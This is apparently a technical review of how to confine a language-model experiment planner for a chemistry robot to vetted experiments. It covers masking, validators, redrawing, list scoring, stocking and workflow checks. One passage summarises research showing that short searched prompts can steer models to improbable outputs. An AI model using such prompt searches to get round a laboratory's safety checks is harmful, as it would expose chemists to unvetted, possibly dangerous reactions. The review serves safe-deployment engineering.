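Experiment planners usually ask the model to reason before it recommends anything, and a strict format might interfere with that reasoning. This has been disputed since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues compared JSON mode, format instructions in the prompt, and free answers converted to the format in a second step. They concluded that strict formats may hinder reasoning-heavy tasks but help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems. Picking an experiment from a list resembles both kinds of task, because the model reasons first and then chooses from fixed options.

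The company .txt published a reply the same year. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company attributed the drop to unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained runs.

A theoretical result from 2025 supported the critics of strict formats. In CRANE, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues proved that a grammar with finitely many outputs and no room for reasoning limits a model to a class of problems called TC⁰, which a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however large the input. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it needs to write out intermediate steps to solve problems that require more. The result applies to a bare list of experiment codes, which leaves no room for those steps.

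Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. They gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models got 61.5 percent right when they answered freely. When the prompt asked for a format such as JSON but no mask was applied, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. Adding the mask lowered it to 55.7 percent, so most of the loss came from the instruction. Many answers became shorter under the instruction, and the models made the most mistakes where the length changed most.

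Commercial models were less affected. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher with enforced JSON than with free answers. GPT-5.4 nano also coped with JSON, but when the mask enforced XML, another data format, its accuracy on competition mathematics dropped from 88.9 to 29.5 percent. It wrote placeholders, such as a promise to proceed by algebra, instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered only JSON. A laboratory that uses its own grammar should therefore test whether its model still gives sensible answers in that format.

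The risk is greatest for small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that producing the format can take up a large part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and describes the worrying outcome as "wrong answer, valid schema". The schema may also force intermediate results into fields that developers designed for other software. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* scores structure and content separately because perfect JSON doesn't correct a model's misunderstanding of the task.

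The newest tests, from October 2026, support using the mask. Nguyen and colleagues start from the formula for M(y). Every Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability of a permitted text. Masking therefore never makes a correct answer less likely, provided the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The team compared eleven open models with and without the mask, using identical prompts. The constrained versions did as well or better. Gains were most consistent, reaching 17.4 percent, when the grammar also encoded something about the answer, such as that it has exactly eight letters.

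This proof is compatible with the distortion described above, because it compares masking with unmasked decoding, while the distortion is measured against conditioning. In the base example, masking did not lower the probability of potassium carbonate, which is 40 percent with or without the mask, but conditioning would have raised it to 93 percent. Nguyen and colleagues count every answer outside the format as a failure, so by their measure even a distorted choice is an improvement. The comparison with conditioning matters more for a laboratory that can redraw a proposal or score the whole list, because it has a better alternative than failure.

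The proof also holds the reasoning fixed. If the grammar restricts the reasoning as well, the result depends on which lines of thought it excludes. In tests of this, forcing models to begin with the phrase "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 percent on competition mathematics.

### Reasoning freely and constraining the final choice

Both sides of the dispute support the same arrangement, in which the model reasons without a grammar and the mask applies only to the final record. There are three common ways to do it:

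- The model answers freely, and a second request asks it to put the answer into the required format.
- The model uses its built-in thinking mode, which writes hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and the mask covers only the reply.
- The model reasons and answers in one text, and the mask switches on when the model writes a particular token.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods, a second request and thinking, in 72 combinations of model, task and format. The second request significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in 2, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

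The third way adds fewer tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper from Nguyen and colleagues' group, reports only 5 to 20 extra. The main difficulty is choosing the trigger that switches on the mask. If the trigger can also occur in ordinary reasoning, as an opening brace can, the mask may switch on too early and cut the reasoning short. The paper uses the token that normally ends the model's text. When the model produces that token, the software switches on the mask and has the model write the record instead of stopping.

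This arrangement is also likely to reduce the distortion. If the prompt lists the 38 experiments and the reasoning ends by naming one of them, the model will assign nearly all its probability to that entry when it writes the record. The mask then has little off-list probability to redistribute.

The guarantee now covers only the constrained record at the end of the reply. The free reasoning before it can mention anything, including sodium hydride in DMF, so the program that controls the robot must read only the record. A program that searches the whole reply for something that looks like a recipe would remove the protection.

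### When the preferred option is not on the list

Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer. A vetted list often fails this condition because it leaves out every good experiment that nobody has reviewed. Some tools that check code while a model writes it have a similar problem. They reject some valid programs because they do not support every feature of the programming language.

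Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* that Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.3 percent of a set of programming problems with a TypeScript checker, compared with 82.3 percent without it. In a second experiment, they used a simpler language, TOML, for which they could build a checker that accepted everything valid. That checker improved results by 2.5 to 54 percent, with the smallest model gaining the most. When they removed features from it, performance fell by as much as 97 percent.

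In one of their cases, the model was going to call a function named `isPalindrome` and define it further down, which TypeScript allows but the checker did not. The model had already written "is" when the checker blocked the rest of the name, so it completed the word as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then tried to add the missing logic in a helper function that the program never called. The program passed the type check but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same forced choice sent the model into a loop that lasted until the time or token limit.

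A forced experiment would be harder to notice. If the model gives sodium carbonate the highest probability but the grammar forces it to write sodium hydride, the record looks the same as if sodium hydride had been highly probable. The model may then fill in later fields to match, for example by choosing a solvent that suits sodium hydride. The laboratory would use materials and time on the experiment, and the next prompt would present the result as the outcome of a deliberate choice. A forced format can also prevent a model from declining a request it would otherwise have refused, because the grammar may not permit a refusal.

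When a model writes names without a mask, the probability it assigns to off-list names shows its preference for unlisted options. This warning sign is lost when the prompt offers only codes. Sodium carbonate, for example, has no code, so the off-list probability may be close to zero even if the model would rate every listed option poor.

The remedy is to add a permitted entry that means "none of these". Picking it runs no experiment, so chemists have nothing more to vet. When the model picks it, the laboratory's software can pass the decision to a chemist or let a Bayesian optimizer choose from the same list. The model's stated reasons can help chemists decide what to add to the list.

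The position of this entry matters. Suppose the laboratory simply adds "none of these" to the list of bases. A model that wants sodium carbonate may still begin with "sodium", and from there the mask leads only to sodium hydride. The model has to decide before it starts on a name, so the schema should begin with a separate field:

```json
"decision": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["choose from list", "none of these"]
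}
```

The rest of the grammar depends on this field. After "none of these", the grammar permits only the end of the record, and after "choose from list", it requires a complete experiment. The prompt must show the full list and explain when to decline, because without the list the model cannot detect that its preferred base is missing. The model should write out its reasoning before it fills in the field.

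A model may decline to choose from the list too rarely, because it has been instructed to be helpful, or so often that the campaign stalls. The laboratory can check for both problems using a past reaction with known results. It leaves only poor conditions on the list and counts how often the model declines, then restores the good conditions and counts again. If the two rates are about the same, the model is not declining because the list is bad, and the laboratory should reword the prompt before relying on the option to decline.

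## Checking proposals after they are written

A laboratory can also let the model write without a mask and check each finished proposal with a validator, which is ordinary software that accepts or rejects it before anything runs. If the robot takes commands only from the validator, a validator that accepts only the 38 vetted experiments confines the robot to the same set as a correct grammar would. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) describes scientific software built on this principle, in which a call that violates a tool's schema never executes and a valid call runs the same procedure whichever model issued it.

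The validator receives the whole record and can run any program on it. It can add up masses, estimate how hot a mixture would get if the cooling failed, or look up how much solvent is left in a bottle. If it rejects a proposal, the laboratory still needs an experiment to run and can get one in several ways.

### Rejecting and redrawing

The simplest way is to try again:

1. The model writes a complete proposal without a mask.
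2. The validator looks it up in the permitted set.
3. If the proposal is there, the robot runs it. If not, the software discards it and the model starts again from the same prompt.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Let p be the share of the model's proposals that are permitted. A permitted proposal y appears on the first draw with probability P(y), on the second with probability (1 − p)P(y), and so on. The total is

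P(y) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = P(y)/p

This is the conditioned probability C(y), so redrawing avoids the distortion that masking can cause. The model needs 1/p draws on average. In the earlier example with three bases, p is 43 percent, so it needs about 2.3.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* points out that there is no limit on how many draws it can take to get a proposal that passes the check. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of passing, the average is 100 draws, and about one search in 20 takes more than 300. The laboratory has to set a maximum and run nothing if the software reaches it without an accepted proposal. At temperature 0, redrawing is useless because the model would write the same rejected proposal every time.

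When p is low, the validator's mistakes also make up a larger share of accepted proposals. If 1 percent of the model's proposals are permitted and a bug lets through another 0.1 percent, one in eleven accepted proposals is unvetted.

Rejections can be used to estimate what share of the model's output is permitted. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) do this by counting draws. If it takes T draws to collect k accepted results, the estimate is (k − 1)/(T − 1). They apply the formula to single tokens, but it also works for whole proposals. For example, ten accepted proposals in 24 draws give 9/23, or 39 percent. If this figure fell sharply during a campaign, the chemists would know that the results were leading the model away from their list.

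*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that needs fewer draws while keeping the exact probabilities. After each draw, CARS uses a grammar checker to find which tokens would have been invalid at each position in the text. It stores these tokens in a prefix tree and removes their probability from later draws. ASAp, described earlier, keeps a similar record but generates every text under a mask, which distorts its early outputs.

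In one test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote molecules from three chemical families in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structures. Collecting 100 different molecules that satisfied the grammar took an average of 793 draws with plain redrawing, 183 with CARS and 100 with masking. On 1,034 database questions, CARS averaged 1.11 draws per question and got 57.8 percent right, compared with 52.5 percent for masking.

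When the Qwen models wrote test files for a database program with the grammar in the prompt, neither CARS nor any other exact method got 100 valid texts within 2,000 draws. CARS works worst when texts go wrong late and in many different ways, because each failure then rules out very little. A limit on total mass could cause this problem, since a recipe may exceed the limit only in its last few fields.

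### Sending back an error message

When a proposal fails, the software can tell the model what was wrong instead of drawing a new proposal from scratch. If the model proposes sodium hydride in DMF, the software might reply that the list does not allow this base with this solvent. The model revises the proposal, and the validator checks it again. When p is small, this can take far fewer attempts than redrawing without feedback.

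The disadvantage is that each message becomes part of the prompt and changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. The message's wording could determine whether the model keeps sodium hydride and switches to THF, or keeps DMF and switches to potassium carbonate. The loop can also get stuck. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, a system of AI agents for drug discovery, report that an agent tends to repeat a failed tool call. A repair loop therefore also needs a maximum number of attempts.

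Some systems use a language model to check proposals. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to turn a chemist's instructions into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot. In one version, a model reviews the finished procedure up to five times, stopping early if it finds no more errors. This reduced errors in chemical amounts by 37 percent for the simplest agent and by more than half for the others. But agents based on a reasoning model still split water additions over several steps, against explicit instructions in both the prompt and the checks. The extra steps were chemically harmless, but a model could overlook a safety rule in the same way.

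A validator's limits also need a reliable source. Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach*, had one model write the operating limits for a simulated plant that turns toluene into benzene. Another model checked proposals against these limits and sent back any that violated them for correction. Over five trials with identical prompts, the temperature range for the heater before the reactor varied from 870–950 K in one trial to 773–1,023 K in another. A proposal of 1,000 K would have passed in only one of the five. The average upper limit, 975 K, was close to the 977 K reported for industrial plants. Such limits are good enough for a simulation, where a mistake only wastes computing time, but nobody has vetted them for a real reactor.

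### Running the nearest permitted experiment

Software can also replace a rejected proposal with the most similar experiment on the list. This requires only one proposal from the model and always produces an experiment on the list. The substitution may be harmless for numbers, such as changing 24 °C to 25 °C, but whether it is harmless for chemicals depends on how the software measures similarity.

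A common measure of how much two names differ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the model proposes sodium hydroxide, which is not among the four permitted bases. Deleting two letters gives sodium hydride, which is on the list, while potassium carbonate is more than ten edits away. Chemists often use sodium hydroxide dissolved in water, but sodium hydride reacts violently with water and releases hydrogen.

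If the software replaces each field separately, the result can fall outside the vetted set. For example, sodium hydroxide in DMF at 25 °C would become sodium hydride in DMF at 25 °C, one of the ten combinations the chemists excluded. To prevent this, the software has to compare complete experiments, or the validator has to recheck the record after the replacement.

Panapitiya and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance to match chemical names when they scored their system, allowing up to five edits. That limit is reasonable for scoring but too loose for choosing a reagent, because "28% ammonia" and "ammonia" are only four edits apart. One of their agents passed "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" to a calculation tool, which then used the wrong concentration.

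Even a safe replacement may not test what the model proposed. The next prompt has to include the experiment the laboratory actually ran, or the model will attribute the yield to the base it proposed instead of the one used. A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by allowing replacements only from a table of synonyms that chemists have approved, such as "DMF" for "dimethylformamide".

### Scoring a fixed list

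List scoring, which the previous section used to correct the distortion from masking, also confines the proposer. The software scores only listed experiments and picks one according to the probability that the unmasked model gives it. It therefore cannot pick an unlisted experiment, and the robot never executes text that the model wrote. The probabilities of the listed experiments sum to p, so the laboratory can also calculate the off-list probability, 1 − p, without drawing any proposals.

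A weakness of this scoring is that each probability applies to one exact text, so a solvent with several names can rank too low. Suppose the model would choose DMF 30 percent of the time, writing "dimethylformamide" in 20 percent of cases, "DMF" in 8 percent and a longer systematic name in 2 percent. If the list contains only "DMF", the solvent scores 8 percent and ranks below one that has a single common name and a probability of 15 percent. To reduce this problem, the laboratory can add up the scores of all the synonyms or include the list's exact names in the prompt. If the model reasons before the scoring, the scores also depend on that reasoning, and a second attempt may give a different ranking.

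The vetted list can change with the state of the laboratory. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) describes a conversational agent that chooses among skills. Before the model sees them, software removes any that the current account data rule out. A laboratory could likewise remove experiments whose reagents have run out. The validator or grammar would also need the shortened list, because a model can propose an experiment that isn't in its prompt.

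### Stocking only vetted materials

A robot can dispense only the reagents loaded into it. If chemists load only vetted materials, the robot cannot dispense an unvetted one, even when the model, the grammar and the validator all fail. This safeguard depends on people loading the right bottles with the right labels.

Stocking does not control how the robot combines the materials. With all four bases and all four solvents on board, the 48 original combinations remain possible. Dividing the work into three sessions would leave only the 38 permitted ones, provided that each experiment uses one base, one solvent and one of the three listed temperatures:

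- THF with all four bases, and the heater limited to 60 °C: 8 experiments
- toluene with sodium hydride: 3 experiments
- toluene, DMF and DMSO with the other three bases: 27 experiments

The drawback is that someone has to change the bottles between sessions, and the proposer can choose only from the current session's bottles. The amounts also need a separate limit, though small bottles help.

### Comparing the methods

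| Method | What keeps unlisted experiments out | Main cost | What it reveals about the model's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Grammar engine | Very little computation | Little, unless the software logs the blocked probability |
| Redrawing | Validator | 1/p draws on average | All rejected proposals and an estimate of p |
| Error messages | Validator | Several attempts with growing prompts | Rejected proposals, though the messages influence all but the first |
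| Nearest entry | Replacement software | One draw and a search of the list | The original proposal, if the software logs it |
| List scoring | Software that picks the entry | Processing every entry | The probability of every entry, and p |
| Stocking | The people who load the machine, for materials only | Changing the stock | The original proposal, if the software logs it |

For a few dozen experiments, list scoring gives the most information and takes little compute, but the laboratory needs access to the model's token probabilities. Redrawing needs only the finished text, so it also works with a rented model, as long as p is not too small.

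A laboratory that uses a mask should still run a validator on the finished proposals. As earlier sections described, engines can allow invalid records, services can ignore parts of a schema, and replies can stop too soon. A validator can also catch errors that the grammar misses. In the molecule test, all the masked molecules satisfied the grammar, but the chemistry program RDKit could read only 70 percent of them, compared with 87 percent of those from CARS. RDKit also applies chemical rules, such as the number of bonds an atom can form, which a grammar for the notation may not capture.

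The validator should be a separate program with its own code. If the mask lets through one bad proposal in 1,000 and the validator independently misses one bad proposal in 1,000, only one in a million gets past both. This calculation fails if the two programs share a fault. For example, if the approved list itself contains a dangerous experiment, both will accept it.

### Checking whole workflows

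A series of valid commands can still make an invalid plan. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from materials research, in which software loads a dataset, trains a statistical model on some of its columns and uses that model to design new materials. Each command may be valid by itself even if the dataset lacks those columns or the model predicts the wrong property. In a chemistry laboratory, heating a vial and sealing it may both be permitted, but doing them in the wrong order could trap gas.

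Schema-gated orchestration checks the whole workflow before any step runs, including the order of the steps and the data that pass between them. The language model can discuss the plan freely, but nothing can run without passing the check. If a value is missing or invalid, the system asks the user about it.

Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 industrial experts, who wanted both predictable execution and the freedom to change plans in conversation. They then had three language models score 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on each quality. Only two systems reached 3.5 on both: OpenAI's function calling in strict mode, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate. The models' scores mostly agreed, but they were based on public documentation, which does not always match what a service enforces. A test version of the proposed system was still in development, so the study did not measure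 how many errors it would prevent. Strickland and colleagues expect the main drawback to be limited coverage, since the system has to refuse any unregistered task.

Passing such a check does not make an experiment worthwhile. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) distinguishes between a workflow that matches its schemas, one whose execution people can verify, and one whose evidence answers the research question. Schema validation ensures only the first of these.

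Mozi restricts each agent to the tools for its role. An agent that searches the literature, for example, has no access to the compute-intensive simulations of how molecules bind to proteins. Other software checks the data between steps, and the workflow pauses for human approval at important decisions.

Cao and colleagues compared Mozi with Biomni, another biomedical agent, on 54 classification tasks. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, Mozi got 33 right and Biomni got 20. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 and Biomni got 23. These scores measure accuracy, and the two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much Mozi's restrictions contributed or how many forbidden actions they blocked. In three simulated drug searches, Mozi finished in 35 to 49 minutes even though ten of the binding simulations failed. Its agents still sometimes invented parameters for their tools.

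### An agent with approved limits

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of checking on a real instrument. They were looking for the best way to join two molecules of p-toluidine into an azo dye. Of the plate's 28 wells, 24 held six oxidant systems at four amounts each, and four held controls. People prepared every well by hand, and the agent could select only registered wells, so the campaign was also a strict form of stocking. The agent chose which wells to measure by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass.

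The researcher had to approve limits on the method, the wells and the number of injections, and also switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent could reach the instrument only through two programs. The first, on the laboratory server, compared each request with the approved limits and confirmed that the sample existed. The second, on the instrument's own computer, checked that the method was on a list of approved methods and that the instrument was free.

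During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

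A grammar could not have caught any of these, because they depended on the state of the campaign or the instrument. A request for a well can be correct the first time and a duplicate if it is repeated a minute later. Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when it did not yet have permission to act, it posted its request for the researcher to review.

No submission used an unapproved method, and none of the refusals involved an attempt to use one, so the campaign does not show how well the check for unapproved methods would stop an agent that tried. Liu and colleagues also did not test the emergency stop.

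The limit on injections was weaker than it looked. Someone raised it outside the approval step, although the campaign used exactly 20 injections and would have fit within the original limit. The limit also did not count 11 injections that the agent submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all of these checks were operational, so none of them assessed chemical hazards.

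Within these limits, the agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. It got usable data from 26 wells and found that potassium permanganate at the highest amount gave the most product. A separate analysis with the instrument maker's software confirmed this result.

Because the researcher had asked for every well, the campaign could not show how good the agent's choices are when injections are limited. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the same agent, based on Claude Opus 5, requested wells and received the measurements already on file. The agent never identified the best well with one or two injections, identified it in two of three campaigns with four, and always identified it with eight or more. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. When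 it had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at the 21st.

A random order is easy to beat on this plate, because measuring the highest amount of each of the six oxidants would have found the best well within six injections. The simulated campaigns covered only this one plate, with at most three runs per limit. Liu and colleagues left the comparison with Bayesian optimization for future work.

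## Comparing the guarantee with that of a classical optimizer

Grammar-constrained decoding can confine a language model to the same experiments as a Bayesian optimizer that chooses from a finite list. The two still choose among those experiments differently, and the language model lacks some of the optimizer's other properties.

### The reachable set of each proposer

Let P(y | c, h, s) be the probability that a proposer names experiment y when it has the prompt c and the history of results h, and its random draws start from the seed s. Its reachable set is

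R = ⋃ {y : P(y | c, h, s) > 0}

where the union runs over all prompts, histories and seeds. The proposer cannot leave the safe set S if R ⊆ S, which means that every member of R is also a member of S.

A Bayesian optimizer has no prompt. It proposes the entry in its list D with the highest acquisition score. New results change the scores, but every proposal still comes from D, so R ⊆ D. If the software draws its first batch at random from the whole list, it can propose any entry, so R = D.

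An unmasked language model that samples from all its tokens can write any text up to the length limit, including recipes that nobody has vetted.

As proved in the section on grammars, a mask gives texts outside the permitted set L zero probability under every prompt, history and seed, so R ⊆ L. If the texts in L describe exactly the entries of D, the model is confined to the same set as the optimizer. Greedy decoding or top-p truncation may prevent the model from proposing some entries, but neither allows it to propose anything outside D.

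For both proposers, the laboratory then has to check only that D ⊆ S, once for each version of the list. It does not have to repeat the check when it rewords the prompt, extends the history or switches to a different language model.

### Searching for what an unmasked model can write

With greedy decoding, an unmasked model might be unable to produce many texts. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *What's the Magic Word?* using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with which states a control signal can bring a machine into. Here the control signal is a short prompt placed before a fixed text, and an output is reachable if some such prompt makes the model write it.

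They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B or Llama-7B continue the passage with a chosen token. The search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time for the token that came next in the article, and at least 85 percent of the time for the model's 75 most probable tokens. When the target could be any token, however improbable, it succeeded 46 percent of the time with Falcon-7B. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

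A laboratory therefore can't rule out a dangerous reagent just because the model rarely names it. The failed searches don't rule it out either, because a better search or a longer prompt might have succeeded. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which no prompt of a given length can produce an output, but it applies to a single layer of the network, not a whole model. Their experiments covered one-token outputs from older models, so the percentages may not describe current models.

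Later work estimates reachable sets by sampling. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, sort outputs into N categories and calculate how many samples m will reveal, with confidence 1 − δ, every category that has a probability of at least p:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With two categories (vetted and unvetted), 95 percent confidence and p = 0.001, the formula gives a sample size of 3,688. If all the samples are vetted, the laboratory can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's proposals are unvetted. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, a robot that runs 10,000 proposals has a 63 percent chance of running at least one unvetted experiment. The result also holds only for the distribution of prompts used in the test, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and an experiment planner's prompt changes after every batch.

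Other researchers intervene while the model is running. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) works backward from harmful outputs to the prompts and partial texts that lead to them, using a trained classifier to recognize harm. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue that retraining alone cannot certify behavior that depends on the situation, because nobody can list all the situations in advance. They propose feedback control during generation. A mask also acts during generation, but it needs no estimate of the model's behavior because it removes the unwanted outputs.

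### What randomness rules out

Yeow and colleagues' restarts showed how much a language model's proposals can vary from one run to the next. This variation does not weaken the guarantee that every proposal is on the vetted list, because the grammar allows only listed experiments.

Random search is the extreme case, because it does not use earlier results. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) tested it alongside other planning methods under fixed constraints in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*. In most of the tests, it found good experiments more slowly than the Bayesian optimizers, but like them it never violated the constraints.

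The language model's unpredictability does undermine claims about which permitted experiments it will choose, how often, or in what order. For example, someone might claim that sodium hydride will make up at most a tenth of the proposals, or that the mildest conditions will come first. Adding one sentence to the prompt could make either claim false. A classical optimizer's order is also hard to predict before the campaign, because it depends on results that don't exist yet.

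The mask does not limit how many times the proposer can choose an experiment. Chemists may accept an experiment during vetting because they expect the robot to run it once or twice, even though a hundred repetitions overnight would be too risky. They should either judge each entry as if the proposer might choose it every time, or have separate software limit the number of runs.

### Properties beyond membership

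| Property | Bayesian optimization on a list | Masked language model | Possible remedy for the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposal is on the list | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| No repeats | Yes, if the software removes tested entries | No | Remove tested entries from the grammar |
| Same inputs give the same proposal | Usually, with a fixed seed | Not reliably | Log proposals, since the choice itself may not be repeatable |
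| Uncertainty estimate for each entry | Yes | No | Fit a statistical model to the same results |
| Bound on how much poor choices cost | For some acquisition functions, under assumptions | No | Combine the model with a Bayesian optimizer |

To avoid repeating an experiment, the laboratory can delete it from the list after it has been run and rebuild the grammar. The new list is a subset of the old one, so it needs no new safety check. In a prefix tree, the software also has to remove any branch that no longer leads to an entry on the list. For example, if the laboratory deletes "calcium hydride" from the earlier tree of four reagents, the checker must also block "calcium" as a first word.

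The method also works for sets too large to list. Suppose the robot has tested 100 of the trillions of powder mixtures on Yeow and colleagues' card. Each mixture has 12 masses, so excluding all 100 adds at most about 1,200 states to the automaton.

When the model writes a whole batch in a single reply, a grammar that permits 38 codes in every position also permits the same code 16 times. To prevent duplicates, the laboratory can request one proposal at a time and update the grammar after each. Alternatively, the grammar can require the codes in ascending order, which still permits every possible batch of different experiments. If chemists want to repeat an experiment to measure random error, they can schedule the repeat themselves.

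An optimizer normally returns the same proposal when it is rerun with the same code, data and seed. A language model at temperature 0 often does too, but tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the provider may update a hosted model. A log of the prompt, the vetted list and the proposal lets people reconstruct what happened even if they can't get the same proposal again.

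Unlike a Gaussian process, a language model does not give an error range for each entry. Its probabilities describe only which text it is likely to write, so a probability of 60 percent for potassium carbonate does not mean a predicted yield of 60 percent or a 60 percent chance that the reaction will work. The laboratory can fit a Gaussian process to the same results and show its predictions to the language model or to the chemists.

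Theorists measure how poor a choice was by its **regret**, the difference between the best possible outcome and the outcome of the chosen experiment. If the best yield on the list is 90 percent and the first three experiments yield 60, 80 and 90 percent, their regrets are 30, 10 and 0 percentage points, a total of 40. An algorithm has sublinear regret if this total grows more slowly than the number of experiments, so that the average regret approaches zero. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, note that the upper-confidence-bound rule has sublinear regret when its exploration weight follows a suitable schedule. The proof assumes that the outcome varies about as smoothly as in the Gaussian process model.

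A mask gives no such bound, because a masked model could keep choosing the same poor experiment forever. Removing tested entries from the list is a crude substitute. With 38 experiments, any proposer will then have tested the best one by the 38th run, although measurement noise may still hide it. This doesn't help with the 30,000 cyanation conditions when a campaign is limited to 192 experiments.

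Combining a language model with a classical optimizer can restore a proven bound on regret. *LLINBO* (2025) proves one for language-model proposals used together with a Gaussian process. In *LABO* (2026), the language model predicts outcomes, a statistical model learns how far those predictions differ from real measurements, and total regret is again sublinear under the stated assumptions. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) shows that the bound loosens but still holds when the language model recommends an unreasonable region. All three results depend on assumptions about the statistical model, and none of them protects against unsafe experiments on the list.

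### Optimizers with a constraint function

Some classical optimizers can also propose unvetted combinations. Hickman and colleagues observed that most optimization software treated every combination of the supplied options as available. If the user entered a temperature range of 10 to 100 °C, that range applied to both water and tetrahydrofuran, even though tetrahydrofuran boils at a lower temperature. Such an optimizer would make the same mistakes as a language model whose schema has a separate list for each field.

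Their solution was to let the user supply a constraint function c(x), a short program that labels any proposed experiment x as feasible or infeasible. They built it into Gryffin, a Bayesian optimizer for chemistry, which then searched for its next experiment as follows:

1. Draw random experiments and keep only those that c(x) labels feasible.
2. Change each one in small steps to improve its acquisition score.
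3. Reject any step that would make the experiment infeasible, or stop there.
4. Propose the best experiment found.

Another version of the search combines and mutates experiments. If a resulting experiment is infeasible, the software moves it back to the edge of the feasible region.

One of the tests simulated a reaction that attaches organic groups to buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. The optimizer could set a temperature from 100 to 150 °C and two flow rates from 0 to 200 microliters per minute. The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microliters per minute, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. Gryffin stayed within these limits and found cheap, high-yield conditions faster than the other methods. It also met the constraints in a search for battery molecules, where requiring the molecules to be easy to make reduced the candidates from 1,408 to 959.

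The constraint function does the same job for the optimizer as the grammar does for the language model, and a mistake in either can admit a dangerous experiment. A laboratory could use one constraint function for both: it would apply the function to all 48 combinations in the earlier example and build the grammar from the 38 that pass. If temperatures or flow rates are continuous, the laboratory cannot list every feasible point, so chemists have to vet the rule itself. The optimizer's search also becomes slow if less than about 1 percent of the combinations are feasible, because most of the random draws in the first step fail.

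Hickman and colleagues distinguish these hard constraints from soft ones, which steer the optimizer away from a region but still allow it to go there. A list of approved reagents in a language model's prompt works like a soft constraint. The word "constrained" can also mislead about which experiments must satisfy the constraints. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) explains that constrained Bayesian optimization aims for a final answer that satisfies the constraints, whereas safe Bayesian optimization, the kind a robot needs, requires every experiment along the way to satisfy them with high probability.

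### When the order of experiments matters

A list of safe experiments can still permit an unsafe sequence. Suppose a laboratory reuses one reactor and runs two of the 38 vetted experiments:

1. Sodium hydride in THF at 25 °C
2. Potassium carbonate in DMSO at 60 °C

If some sodium hydride remains in the reactor after the first run, the second run heats it in DMSO above the temperature at which that mixture began to decompose in the Corteva test. A trace might be harmless, but the chemists approved the second experiment for a clean reactor. Even if the reactor is clean, leftovers from the two runs could mix in a shared waste bottle.

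Quantities also add up across experiments. If every experiment sends 30 mL to a one-liter waste bottle, the first 33 fit and the 34th makes it overflow. A solvent can run out in the same way.

A fixed list fails in these cases whichever proposer uses it. The Bayesian optimizer scores each entry by its predicted outcome and the masked model chooses among the permitted texts, but neither the list nor the grammar has a rule connecting one run to the next. Mentioning the residue in the prompt would probably influence the language model's choice, but would not guarantee it.

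The remedy is to make the list depend on the state of the equipment. In the reactor example, three states are enough:

| What the reactor has held since it was last cleaned | Permitted experiments |
|---|---|
| Neither sodium hydride nor DMF or DMSO | 38 |
| Sodium hydride | 20, all in toluene or THF |
| DMF or DMSO | 33, none with sodium hydride |

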